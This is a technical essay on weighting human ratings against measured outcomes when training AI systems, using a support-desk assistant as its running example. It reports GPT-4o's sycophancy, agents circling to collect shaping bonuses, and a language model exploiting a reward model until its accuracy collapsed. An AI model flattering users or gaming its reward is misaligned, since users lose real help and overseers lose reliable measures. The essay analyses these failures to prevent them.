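In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This fits the idea that a rating can differ from the eventual outcome. It also shows that a large developer considers the weighting of approval a plausible cause of a serious failure, though OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The case doesn't show how much of the failure the weighting caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI hasn't published the weights or a separate test of the thumbs signal.

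### Letting outcomes choose the weight

If the goal is the solve rate, the company can train with several values of w instead of guessing one, and keep the value that gives the best outcomes on tickets not used in training. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that does this continuously. A contextual bandit is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees a case, picks an action and observes a score for that action only. The paper's agent starts with a batch of cases that experts have fully labelled, much as a new support assistant might start with reviewers' ratings of every possible reply.

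Treating those labels as outcomes can be much worse than ignoring them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the second of two actions is truly better by Δ/2, but the experts rate it worse by the same amount. With around 1/Δ³ expert labels, a standard algorithm may go without trying the better action for a number of rounds that grows exponentially in 1/Δ.

Their algorithm, ARRoW-CB, works as follows:

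1. For each of several candidate weights, it trains a policy on a weighted sum of the expert labels and the outcomes observed so far.
2. It scores each policy on new outcomes before using them for training, and divides each observed cost by the probability of having taken that action, to correct for the actions it didn't try.
3. It follows the weight with the best record, but picks a random action a small share of the time so that it keeps learning about the alternatives.

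As long as "outcomes only" is one of the candidates, the guaranteed performance is nearly as good as for learning from outcomes alone, with a small penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The expert labels also lose influence over time, because their number is fixed while outcomes keep accumulating. Any weight that counts outcomes at all therefore eventually gives them almost all the influence. Ratings given a fixed weight in the reward don't lose influence this way, because every new answer brings a new rating.

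Zhang and colleagues tested the method on outcomes simulated from 524 classification datasets, with expert labels that ranged from perfect to completely misleading. With eight candidate weights, the method did better overall than using either source alone, weighting both equally, or choosing only between the two extreme weights. When every expert label was wrong, learning from outcomes alone was slightly better, because the algorithm needs some outcomes to detect that the labels are useless.

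The paper also covers the opposite case, where the experts are right and the observed feedback is flawed. In this case, the algorithm averages each source separately so that the growing amount of feedback doesn't outweigh the expert labels, and it sets the weight using expert labels held out from training. A company that treats informed ratings as its goal would need this version.

When outcomes are scarce, choosing the weight with the best measured solve rate tends to overstate how well the chosen assistant performs. If the company tries eight weights, makes 100 calls for each, and all eight assistants are equally good, the one with the highest measured solve rate will look about 7 percentage points better than it is. The company should therefore call a new random sample of customers before reporting that assistant's solve rate.

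### Checks during training

A weight that was safe at the start may not stay safe, so the company has to measure the bias again on random tickets from the current assistant. A large shift takes few tickets to detect. If the bias has gone from zero to 0.30, and the difference between rating and outcome still has a variance of 0.17, a standard 5% test on about 15 tickets with both a rating and an outcome will detect the shift 80% of the time.

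Retraining the reward model on fresh ratings solves part of the problem. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total policy change into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final reference score by βd log k. But in their setup the raters are right by definition. Fresh ratings from the support desk's reviewers would keep the reward model in line with the reviewers' judgments, including their preference for warm replies.

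The most direct rule is to stop training when ratings rise and outcomes don't. Flat outcomes have to count as a warning, as Sahoo and Shenk's experiment illustrates. They logged a correctness score beside the training reward, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The model started at chance level, so its score began near zero, and it stayed there as the model stopped answering. A rule that stopped training only when the score fell would never have stopped this run, even though accuracy dropped by 43 percentage points. Recording a missing answer as a failure would have shown the drop immediately.

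For the company, the hard part is the number of phone calls. Suppose training has moved the assistant from terse fixes to warm replies, so the solve rate has fallen from 0.60 to 0.50. To detect this 80% of the time with a two-sided 5% test, the number of calls for each version must be

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.24+0.25)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

or 770 in total. The rise in ratings from 0.40 to 0.80 would show up with about four rated tickets per version. With only 100 calls, split evenly between the versions, the company would miss the fall about five times in six, and would see a large improvement in ratings with no significant change in outcomes.

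Using each version's own ratings as a control variate reduces the number of calls needed to about 246 per version, if the correlation within each version is still 0.6. Repeated checks require more calls, because ten independent checks at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate to about 5% takes a stricter test and roughly 650 calls per version without the control variate, or more than 7,000 in total for ten checkpoints and the starting version.

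The company could also apply a stricter rule and continue training only if it can show that the solve rate hasn't fallen by more than 0.05. If the true rate is still 0.60, a one-sided 5% test needs about 1,190 calls per version to show this 80% of the time. A company with 100 calls has far too few for this test and would do better to keep w at zero and use the ratings only to reduce noise. A company whose script can check logins automatically could run the test overnight.

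## Where human feedback enters a step-by-step learner

When a ticket takes several steps, the company can use ratings to influence which step the assistant tries next and base the reward on outcomes alone. Giving ratings a fixed weight in the reward keeps the reviewers' preferences in the objective permanently, while some alternatives let the assistant use ratings early in training and still end up with the policy that solves the most tickets.

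Many step-by-step learners keep an action value Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual. After each step, they move this estimate a little toward

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. This is known as bootstrapping, because the agent updates one estimate using another. Most of the time it then picks the action with the highest value. Ratings can enter in four places.

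| Entry point | What the agent does with a rating | Can it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Adds it to the reward at each step | Yes |
| Action choice | Adds it to the action values, but only when picking an action | No, if its weight fades to zero |
| Evidence | Counts it as a vote on which action is right | Yes, if raters share a mistake |
| Potential | Receives the change in rating from one state to the next | No, if finished tickets have a potential of zero |

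### How approval turns into a loop

Suppose a reviewer gives the assistant 0.1 for every sensible question it asks the customer, and solving the ticket earns 1. With a discount of γ = 0.99, an assistant that asks questions forever collects

$$0.1 + 0.1(0.99) + 0.1(0.99)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-0.99} = 10$$

which is ten times the reward for solving the ticket. The reviewer would have to give less than about 0.01 per question for solving it to pay better.

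In the classic case, from 1998, designers rewarded a simulated bicycle for progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles collecting that reward (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent started in the top left corner and earned 1 for reaching the bottom right, plus 1 for every move right or down. At a discount of 0.99, walking straight to the goal is worth about 33, while stepping back and forth between two squares is worth about 50 because it earns the bonus every other step. The agent got worse at finding the goal the longer it trained.

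### The Mountain Car experiment

Knox and colleagues compared adding ratings to the reward with adding them to action values. Their simulated car starts between two hills and has to go back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. It gets −1 at every step until then, so its score is roughly minus the number of steps. A person watches and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent trains a model Ĥ(s, a) to predict that feedback from similar earlier situations. The two methods were

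$$R' = R + w\hat H(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad a = \arg\max_a\,\big[\,Q(s,a) + w\hat H(s,a)\,\big]$$

Human feedback can change the reward that the agent learns from. In action biasing, it changes only which action the agent picks.

Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, acted as trainers. They gave feedback for ten episodes, starting before the car had learned anything, after 20 episodes (when its policy was mediocre) or after 60 (when it was good but imperfect). Each run lasted 500 episodes. The researchers planned 120 sessions, ten for each combination of trainer, start time and method, and later removed one reward session because the trainer couldn't get the car to the goal within 2,500 steps. For comparison, they ran the same learning algorithm without feedback 50 times from optimistic starting values and 50 times from pessimistic ones.

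Action biasing beat both versions without feedback at all three start times, over the whole run and over the last 100 episodes. After a correction for the runs' different starting positions, its advantage over the optimistic version was less clear for the latest start. Average scores were between −98 and −104 with action biasing, compared with −131 to −162 when the predicted feedback went into the reward. The reward method also improved performance at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the end of training and took about 100 more to recover.

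Knox and colleagues blame bootstrapping. When predicted feedback is part of the reward, the agent in effect learns two values and adds them up:

$$Q = Q_R + Q_{\hat H}$$

The second term sums the approval that the agent expects at all later steps. But the trainer already considered long-run effects when rating each step, so the sum counts those effects repeatedly. If a reviewer rates each step by her estimate of the chance that the ticket gets solved, and her ratings average 0.7, then a three-step solution gets a total of 2.1 and a ten-step solution gets 7. Action biasing uses each predicted rating once, which amounts to giving human feedback a discount factor of zero.

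The timing fits this account, since bootstrapping takes time to carry predicted approval back through earlier steps. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiment covered only one simulated task and didn't try discounts for human feedback between zero and one. Some of the feedback models, if followed alone, would have left the car circling forever from certain starting positions. Encouragingly, the combined agents did about as well with these models as with the others.

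The researchers also wanted human influence to disappear eventually, so that task reward alone would determine the final policy. A fixed schedule wouldn't work, because the trainer could step in at any time. They therefore kept a trace eᵢ for each feature fᵢ that describes the situation (scaled from 0 to 1), and set the weight to

$$w = c\,\frac{\sum_i e_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where c is the maximum weight. Whenever the trainer gives feedback, each trace rises to the current value of its feature, unless it is already higher. Otherwise it shrinks by a factor of 0.9998 per step. The weight is therefore high in situations like those the trainer has just judged and low elsewhere. If reviewers spent a week on billing tickets, their ratings would strongly affect the handling of billing tickets for a while and hardly affect login tickets. In Mountain Car the weight fell to about a tenth over 100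 episodes, which may be why the reward method eventually recovered.

### Feedback that changes as the agent improves

A stored model of feedback assumes that people judge the same action the same way throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested this with online participants who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers told each participant that their dog was either bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route. The average feedback on the first step of that route, on a scale from −50 to 50, was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

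The paper concludes that feedback resembles the advantage, which in terms of action values is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the support assistant can reply with a generic template, a help article or a specific fix. Reviewers giving exactly this kind of feedback would rate the replies as follows.

| Reply | Share solved | Feedback while it mostly sends templates | Feedback while it mostly sends fixes |
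|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 20% | 0 | −0.4 |
| Help article | 50% | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Specific fix | 60% | +0.4 | 0 |

Reviewers prefer the specific fix to the article both early and late in training. But suppose 90% of their ratings of articles came early and 90% of their ratings of fixes came late. A model that averages the stored ratings would score articles at 0.26 and fixes at 0.04, reversing the reviewers' preference.

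The researchers saw a version of this on a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to train TAMER, the method that stores feedback in a model, to keep the robot still when a ball was in view. They then trained it to drive forward when only a cylinder was in view. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer gave it a single reward, but it then drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted feedback for staying below that for driving.

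COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) puts feedback directly into the policy gradient in place of the reward, rather than storing it as a target, so any positive feedback makes the action more likely. COACH taught a robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones, although the only trainer was one of the researchers behind COACH. With live feedback, the algorithm also has to work out which action the trainer meant. COACH assigned feedback to the action taken 0.2 seconds earlier, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a delay of just over a second for its task and trainers.

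*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if feedback equals the advantage. The proof uses the fact that, under the current policy, the advantages of all later steps average to zero. This also helps explain Mountain Car. If feedback were the advantage of the current policy, summing future feedback would add noise but no bias, and the agent would not be rewarded for going in circles. The double counting comes from feedback that is positive on average, or that describes a policy the agent no longer follows.

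For the support desk, this affects what the company asks its reviewers. If it asks whether a reply was better than the assistant's usual one, the ratings go out of date with every new version of the assistant. If it asks how likely the reply is to solve the ticket, it can pool the ratings across versions, provided the reviewers manage to answer without comparing the reply to the usual one.

### Ratings as votes on the right action

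Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), avoid turning feedback into a reward at all. They treat each "right" or "wrong" label as evidence about whether an action is the best one. If a label is correct with probability C, and an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal (before considering the labels on other actions) is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

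The agent estimates from task rewards how likely each action is to be the best, multiplies these probabilities by the ones from human feedback, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose outcomes so far give the terse fix a 0.7 probability of being the better style, and one reviewer who is right 80% of the time votes for the warm reply. The products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for terse and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for warm, so the assistant sends the warm reply 63% of the time. Once outcomes raise the probability for terse to 0.99, the same vote lowers it only to about 0.96.

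Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. They scored each method from 0 (no improvement over learning without feedback) to 1 (the maximum). When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for action biasing and 0.54 and 0.11 for adding feedback to the reward. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, action biasing did better on Pac-Man (0.25 to 0.13) and policy shaping did better on Frogger (0.22 to 0.09).

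Policy shaping's main practical advantage is that it has only one setting, C, which a company could estimate from its doubly scored tickets. The other methods also need a reward size and a rate at which the reward's influence fades, and the best values depend on the task. When the researchers enlarged Frogger without changing these settings, policy shaping still helped, but the other methods no longer did.

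The teacher in these tests made random errors. Griffith and colleagues assume the person knows the right answer and that noise sometimes flips the label, so enough labels will always identify the best action. Reviewers who consistently prefer warm replies violate this assumption. At C = 0.8, each vote for the warm reply multiplies the odds that it is the better action by four, so ten votes make the odds about a million to one. If terse fixes solve 60% of tickets and warm replies 50%, the company would eventually need roughly 140 more outcomes per style to offset each additional vote.

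The remedy is to model the error that reviewers share. If the company thinks there is an 80% chance that its reviewers as a group prefer the right style, then even 10,000 unanimous votes should count as odds of no more than four to one, which outcomes can overcome.

### A bonus that cancels itself

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to put guidance in the reward without creating loops. The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), such as a reviewer's estimate of the chance that the ticket will be solved from there. At each step the agent receives the task reward plus

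$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

so it gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves to a less promising one. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the process never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If it ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same total bonus, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

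Suppose the assistant goes back and forth between two states with potentials of 0.5 and 0.6. At γ = 0.99, moving up adds 0.094 and moving back subtracts 0.105. If the assistant starts in the lower state and circles forever, its discounted bonuses sum to −0.5. Solving the ticket from that state also brings a bonus of −0.5, plus the task reward of 1, so solving it is now better. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus may change the best policy in some environment, so only this form is safe for a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works.

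In the earlier example of a failed ticket, the bonuses (with γ = 1) would be +0.10 for asking for the log file, +0.20 for the friendly fix and −0.80 for closing the ticket. The final penalty cancels any undeserved credit for the fix, but only if the agent adds up the bonuses over the whole sequence. An agent that considered only the next bonus would still learn to send friendly fixes.

For a policy gradient that uses full returns, the return from any step becomes

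$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

so the potential is simply a baseline, which adds no bias even when it is wrong. For learners that keep action values, Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), gives a similar interpretation. An agent with the bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose action values start at Φ. Used this way, ratings are a first guess that outcomes gradually overwrite, much as the best estimation weight falls to zero as outcomes accumulate. Wiewiora's result covers agents that store a separate value for every state and action, and doesn't automatically extend to large neural networks.

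The potential must be zero once a ticket is closed, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the company also rates closed tickets and uses those ratings as potentials, 0.80 after a warm reply and 0.40 after a terse fix. The final term then no longer cancels, and the assistant again maximises outcome plus rating, which is 1.30 for the warm reply and 1.00 for the terse fix.

The potential may change during training, for example when the company retrains its reward model. The sum still cancels if the agent uses the same version of Φ(s) for arriving at a state and for leaving it. But many algorithms store old steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee breaks if a stored step uses the updated potential for the state the agent arrives at and the old one for the state it leaves. If new ratings raise the arrival state's potential from 0.60 to 0.80, the stored step's reward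 increases by 0.20, and nothing cancels the increase. Updating both potentials restores the right form at that moment, though the agent faces a slightly different learning problem after every change.

### Advice about actions

People often want to give advice such as "ask for the log file first", which concerns an action and doesn't translate easily into a value for each state. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to convert any such advice into a potential automatically. If the advice pays a reward R†(s, a), their algorithm learns a second value function from its negative, so that on average

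$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\dagger}(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')$$

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). Once Φ has settled, the potential-style bonus equals the original advice on average. The paper argued that the bonus would not change the best policy as long as Φ started at zero. On the grid where the plain bonus had trapped the agent, an agent using the new method learned faster than one without advice. The new method did best at balancing a pole on a cart.

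Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that a bonus designed to equal arbitrary advice on average can change the best policy, despite an earlier proof that it could not. The bonus lowers each action's value by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), but the earlier proof subtracted the initial potential. Subtracting a potential that depends on the action can change which action has the highest value, whereas one that depends only on the state lowers every action's value equally.

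The two reply styles illustrate the error. Suppose each ticket takes one step and the advice is the reviewers' average rating, 0.40 for terse fixes and 0.80 for warm replies. The learned potentials are then −0.40 and −0.80, and since the potential is zero when the ticket ends, the bonuses are +0.40 and +0.80. The terse fix totals 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 and the warm reply 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30, so the assistant picks the warm reply, just as it would with the ordinary blended reward. To recover the right choice, the assistant must add the current potential back when it picks an action, which returns the values to 0.60 and 0.50.

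Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The original method never settled on the shortest route, even with much more random exploration, but the corrected version did. However, when they gave the corrected version good advice, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential keeps falling during learning, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the recommended action.

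Their solution, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from task reward alone, learns the value of the advice separately, and picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

where −Φ is the value of the advice and ξ falls from 1 to 0 in equal steps over the first C episodes. In the two-style example, a support assistant that already knew the true solve rates would send warm replies until ξ dropped below 0.25 and terse fixes from then on. In the experiments, PIES found the best policy despite bad advice and sped up learning with good advice, both on the larger grid and in pole balancing.

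PIES is close to action biasing, except that it adds up advice over future steps, which may be unwise for human feedback, judging by Knox and colleagues' account. We can't tell from the tests whether it is, because simple rules generated all the advice. The researchers also tuned the fade separately for each kind of advice, and on the small grid the best fade lasted 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. A company would therefore have to know roughly how good its reviewers are before it could choose how long the fade should last.

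### What an unchanged optimum leaves open

None of these guarantees ensures fast learning. Suppose ratings set the assistant's initial values at 0.80 for warm replies and 0.40 for terse fixes. If it always picks the reply type with the higher value, outcomes will gradually lower the value of warm replies to 0.50, which is still above 0.40. The assistant will therefore never try a terse fix, even though terse fixes solve 60% of tickets and are still the best policy.

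Random exploration solves this slowly. If the assistant picks at random 10% of the time, it sends a terse fix on one ticket in 20. If each outcome moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward that outcome, the estimated value of terse fixes passes 0.50 after about seven of them. That takes roughly 140 tickets with known outcomes, and the company has 100.

There is much less theory about when guidance helps than about when it is harmless. Bahrpeyma cites a result that learning can be fast when only a few decisions separate an action from an informative reward, and another showing that particular bonuses reduce the data an exploration method needs. Details that in theory don't affect what an agent learns can matter in practice. For example, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding the same constant to every potential made a measurable difference with deep networks.

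The guarantees also don't cover what the agent does before it finishes learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. A low rating for an unauthorised refund is feedback, so it arrives after the money has gone. For this reason, *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) argues for letting an adviser change action probabilities directly, including ruling some actions out. If the company never wants the assistant to issue certain refunds, it should block them rather than rely on a penalty.

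Finally, potential-based shaping also preserves any flaw in the outcome measure, such as an incentive to make customers give up.

### Constraints and outer loops

Another approach is to leave the ratings in the reward and protect the solve rate directly. Let J(π) be the solve rate under policy π, J_H(π) the average rating and J* the highest solve rate the assistant can reach. The company can then solve

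$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)+J_H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J^*$$

so that ratings only decide between policies that solve equally many tickets. The usual method is to maximise (1 + α)J + J_H and raise α whenever the solve rate is too low. In the two-style example, the terse fix wins once

$$0.60(1+\alpha)+0.40 \;>\; 0.50(1+\alpha)+0.80$$

which means α > 3. The ratings then have less than a fifth of the total weight, which is exactly the threshold of w = 0.2 for a fixed reward weight. The constraint finds it without anyone having to know the size of the reviewers' bias.

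Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, using a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar states instead of ratings. Since J* is unknown, they train a companion policy on task reward and increase the weight on task reward when the main policy scores lower than the companion. They report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. A simulated game provides as many scores as the algorithm needs, but at the support desk each comparison of solve rates takes hundreds of phone calls.

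Other methods put the weight itself under the control of outcomes. An inner loop trains the agent on

$$R(s,a) + z(s,a)\,H(s,a)$$

where H is the rating, and an outer loop adjusts z to raise the task reward that the trained agent earns. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lets z vary by state and action, so a company could trust ratings on login tickets and ignore them on billing disputes. In tests on pole balancing and simulated robots, the method made use of helpful bonuses and learned to ignore harmful ones, or even to reverse them. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) similarly learns how to combine a designer's hints with the main reward so that an agent trained on the combination does well on the main reward alone.

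These methods are more flexible than choosing a single w, so they need more outcomes. With a weight for every kind of state and action, the outer loop can more easily fit chance patterns. If three billing replies that reviewers disliked happened to work, the outer loop could learn to reward replies they dislike.

Bahrpeyma describes ADOPS, a 2025 method by Forbes and colleagues that corrects the bonus at each step. It estimates how much task reward and how much bonus each action will bring. If an action is worse than usual on the task, ADOPS reduces its bonus until its total is just below the agent's usual total. Suppose the support assistant currently sends terse fixes, which earn 0.60 in task reward and 0.40 in bonus, for a total of 1.00. A warm reply would earn 0.50 in task reward and 0.80 in bonus, for a total of 1.30, so ADOPS lowers its bonus from 0.80 to just under 0.50. On Montezuma's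 Revenge, a game where rewards are very rare, ADOPS kept the benefit of a curiosity bonus, while earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than exploring without the bonus.

In 2025, Lidayan and colleagues instead let the potential depend on what the agent has learned so far. If such a potential only increases during training and has an upper limit, its increases eventually become negligible, and the agent's task performance then stays within any chosen margin of the best possible.

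ADOPS depends on the agent's own estimates of task reward. With 50 phone calls for each style, an agent that ranked terse fixes and warm replies by measured solve rate would get the order wrong about one time in six, and the correction would then lower the bonus for the better style.

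## Combining a verifier with a reward model in language-model training

If a script can check every reply, the company no longer depends on phone calls for its outcomes. But those outcomes may still teach the assistant nothing, because of how group-based training uses them. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is the distance of its reward from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If every answer passes or every answer fails, that distance is zero for all of them. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) When each of the G answers in a group passes independently with probability p, the chance of this is

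$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, that probability is less than 1% at p = 0.5 but 43% at p = 0.1. So the hard tickets, where the assistant has the most to learn, are the most likely to give no signal.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how often every answer a model samples for a math problem fails. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this happened on 46% of problems in a standard training set and 83% in a harder one. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 40% and 78%. Groups where every answer passes give no signal either, but the model has little left to learn from those problems.

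### Why adding the two scores can go wrong

A reward model gives failed answers different scores, so adding its score to the verifier's result would restore a signal. But reward model scores often have no fixed scale and can outweigh the difference of 1 between pass and fail. Suppose the assistant writes four replies to a ticket about a failed login. The last column shows a method, explained below, that keeps the two signals separate.

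| Reply | Script's verdict | Reward model | Average of the two | Rescaled within passes and fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.05 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 4.0 | 0.05 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

Under the average, reply C gets the highest reward although it failed. Its advantage is +1.14, while reply A, which worked, gets −0.61, so training would make C more likely and A less likely.

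### HERO

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, avoid this with a method from Meta called HERO. It separates the answers that passed from those that failed, then rescales the reward model's scores within each set:

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the answer failed}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if it passed}\end{cases}$$

Here u is where the answer's score falls between the lowest in its set (0) and the highest (1). The parameters α and β set how far the reward model can move the reward. Most of the experiments on problems that are easy to verify set both to 0.05, which gives the four replies the rewards in the last column.

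HERO also gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores are widely spread. It multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by

$$w_{\min}+(w_{\max}-w_{\min})\cdot\text{logistic}\big(k(\sigma_u-\bar\sigma)\big)$$

where σ_u is the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, σ̄ is its running average and k sets how sharply the weight responds. The paper's main text gives a range of 0.5 to 2 for this weight, and its appendix gives 0.4 to 3.

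To motivate the design, Tao and colleagues tested several checkers on 750 answers to 250 hard-to-verify mathematics problems. For the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, an answer counted as correct if its score reached a threshold.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules (math_reward) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Best rules (math_verify in verl) | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
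| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Language model trained to verify | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 74.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

The best rules are more accurate than the reward model at every threshold, but they reject almost a third of correct answers. The reward model can recover many of these, but it then also accepts wrong ones. It was trained on answers that a checker had already marked, so it predicts correctness rather than human approval. A model trained on the support desk's ratings could differ from the verifier more often and more systematically.

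### How much HERO helped

The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems and compared HERO with training on either signal alone. The evaluation used four tests with easily checked answers and two in which GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference.

| Training problems | Easy tests: reward model | Easy tests: verifier | Easy tests: HERO | Hard tests: reward model | Hard tests: verifier | Hard tests: HERO |
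|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

After training on easy problems, HERO beat the verifier by 9.2 points on the hard tests, a gain too large to blame on the choice of test questions. After training on hard-to-verify problems, it beat the better of the verifier and the reward model alone by only 1.7 and 2.3 points. One hard test has 250 problems and the other about 750, and the model answered each problem once, so a gain of 2.3 points could easily be luck. On the smaller test, HERO scored 59.0 in this setting and the reward model alone scored 59.2. The reward model's scores on all four easy tests are identical in the last two rows of the table, which looks like a copying error.

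Results were more consistent with OctoThinker, a weaker 8-billion-parameter model. HERO's averages were 2.0 to 5.6 points higher than those of the better single signal in all three training settings, although HERO did worse than the verifier alone on the 250-problem test after training on easy problems.

Tao and colleagues also tried plain weighted sums, with verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The best of these scored 58.7 on the easy tests and 61.4 on the 250-problem test, barely above the verifier alone at 58.3 and 61.0. HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. The benefit seems to depend on how HERO combines the signals, not just on having both.

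Most of the benefit came from giving graded scores to failed answers. Grading only those answers raised results from 59.4 to 61.4 on the easy tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on the hard ones. A narrow range of 0.05 worked best on easily verified problems, while 0.1 or 0.2 worked better on mixed ones, where the verifier rejects more correct answers. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one changed little. Results rose from 62.0 to 62.8 on the easy tests and fell from 73.2 to 71.4 on the 250-problem test.

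Using the reward model alone was risky. When Tao and colleagues trained a language model on hard-to-verify problems with only the reward model's score as the reward, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, but accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero.

### What the rescaling guarantees

If α + β is below 1, HERO gives every answer that passes the verifier a higher reward than any failing answer to the same prompt. HERO's reward also differs from the verifier's by at most ε = max(α, β), so the 2ε bound on fixed reward weights applies. Before prompt weighting, the policy with the highest average HERO reward therefore has a verified success rate at most 2ε below the best achievable. This gap is at most 10 percentage points when α and β are both 0.05, and at most 20 when both are 0.1.

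Prompt weighting breaks this bound. If weights run from 0.5 to 2, a pass on one prompt can count four times as much as a pass on another. A policy could then trade several passes on low-weight prompts for one on a high-weight prompt. The weight also depends on the policy's own answers, because they determine the spread of the scores.

A bigger problem is that the bound assumes training maximises the average reward, which GRPO does not do if it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four replies all fail and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 6 and 8. HERO rescales these scores to between −0.05 and 0.05, but dividing by the standard deviation undoes the rescaling. The advantages are −1.14, −0.79, 0.61 and 1.31, the same as GRPO would compute from the raw scores. In a group where every reply fails, α therefore has no effect, and the update is the same as training on the reward model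 alone.

HERO probably does divide. Tao and colleagues don't give GRPO's advantage formula, but they trained in verl, an open-source framework. According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the framework divides unless developers change a setting, and the hyperparameters listed for HERO don't include that setting.

However, prompt weighting raised HERO's results from 60.8 to 62.0 on the easy tests and from 69.4 to 73.2 on the 250-problem test. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, multiplying every reward for a prompt by the same weight should have no effect, because the weight cancels. The code may apply the weight after the division, since the paper calls the step "advantage reweighting". If not, either HERO doesn't divide by the standard deviation or the gain is noise.

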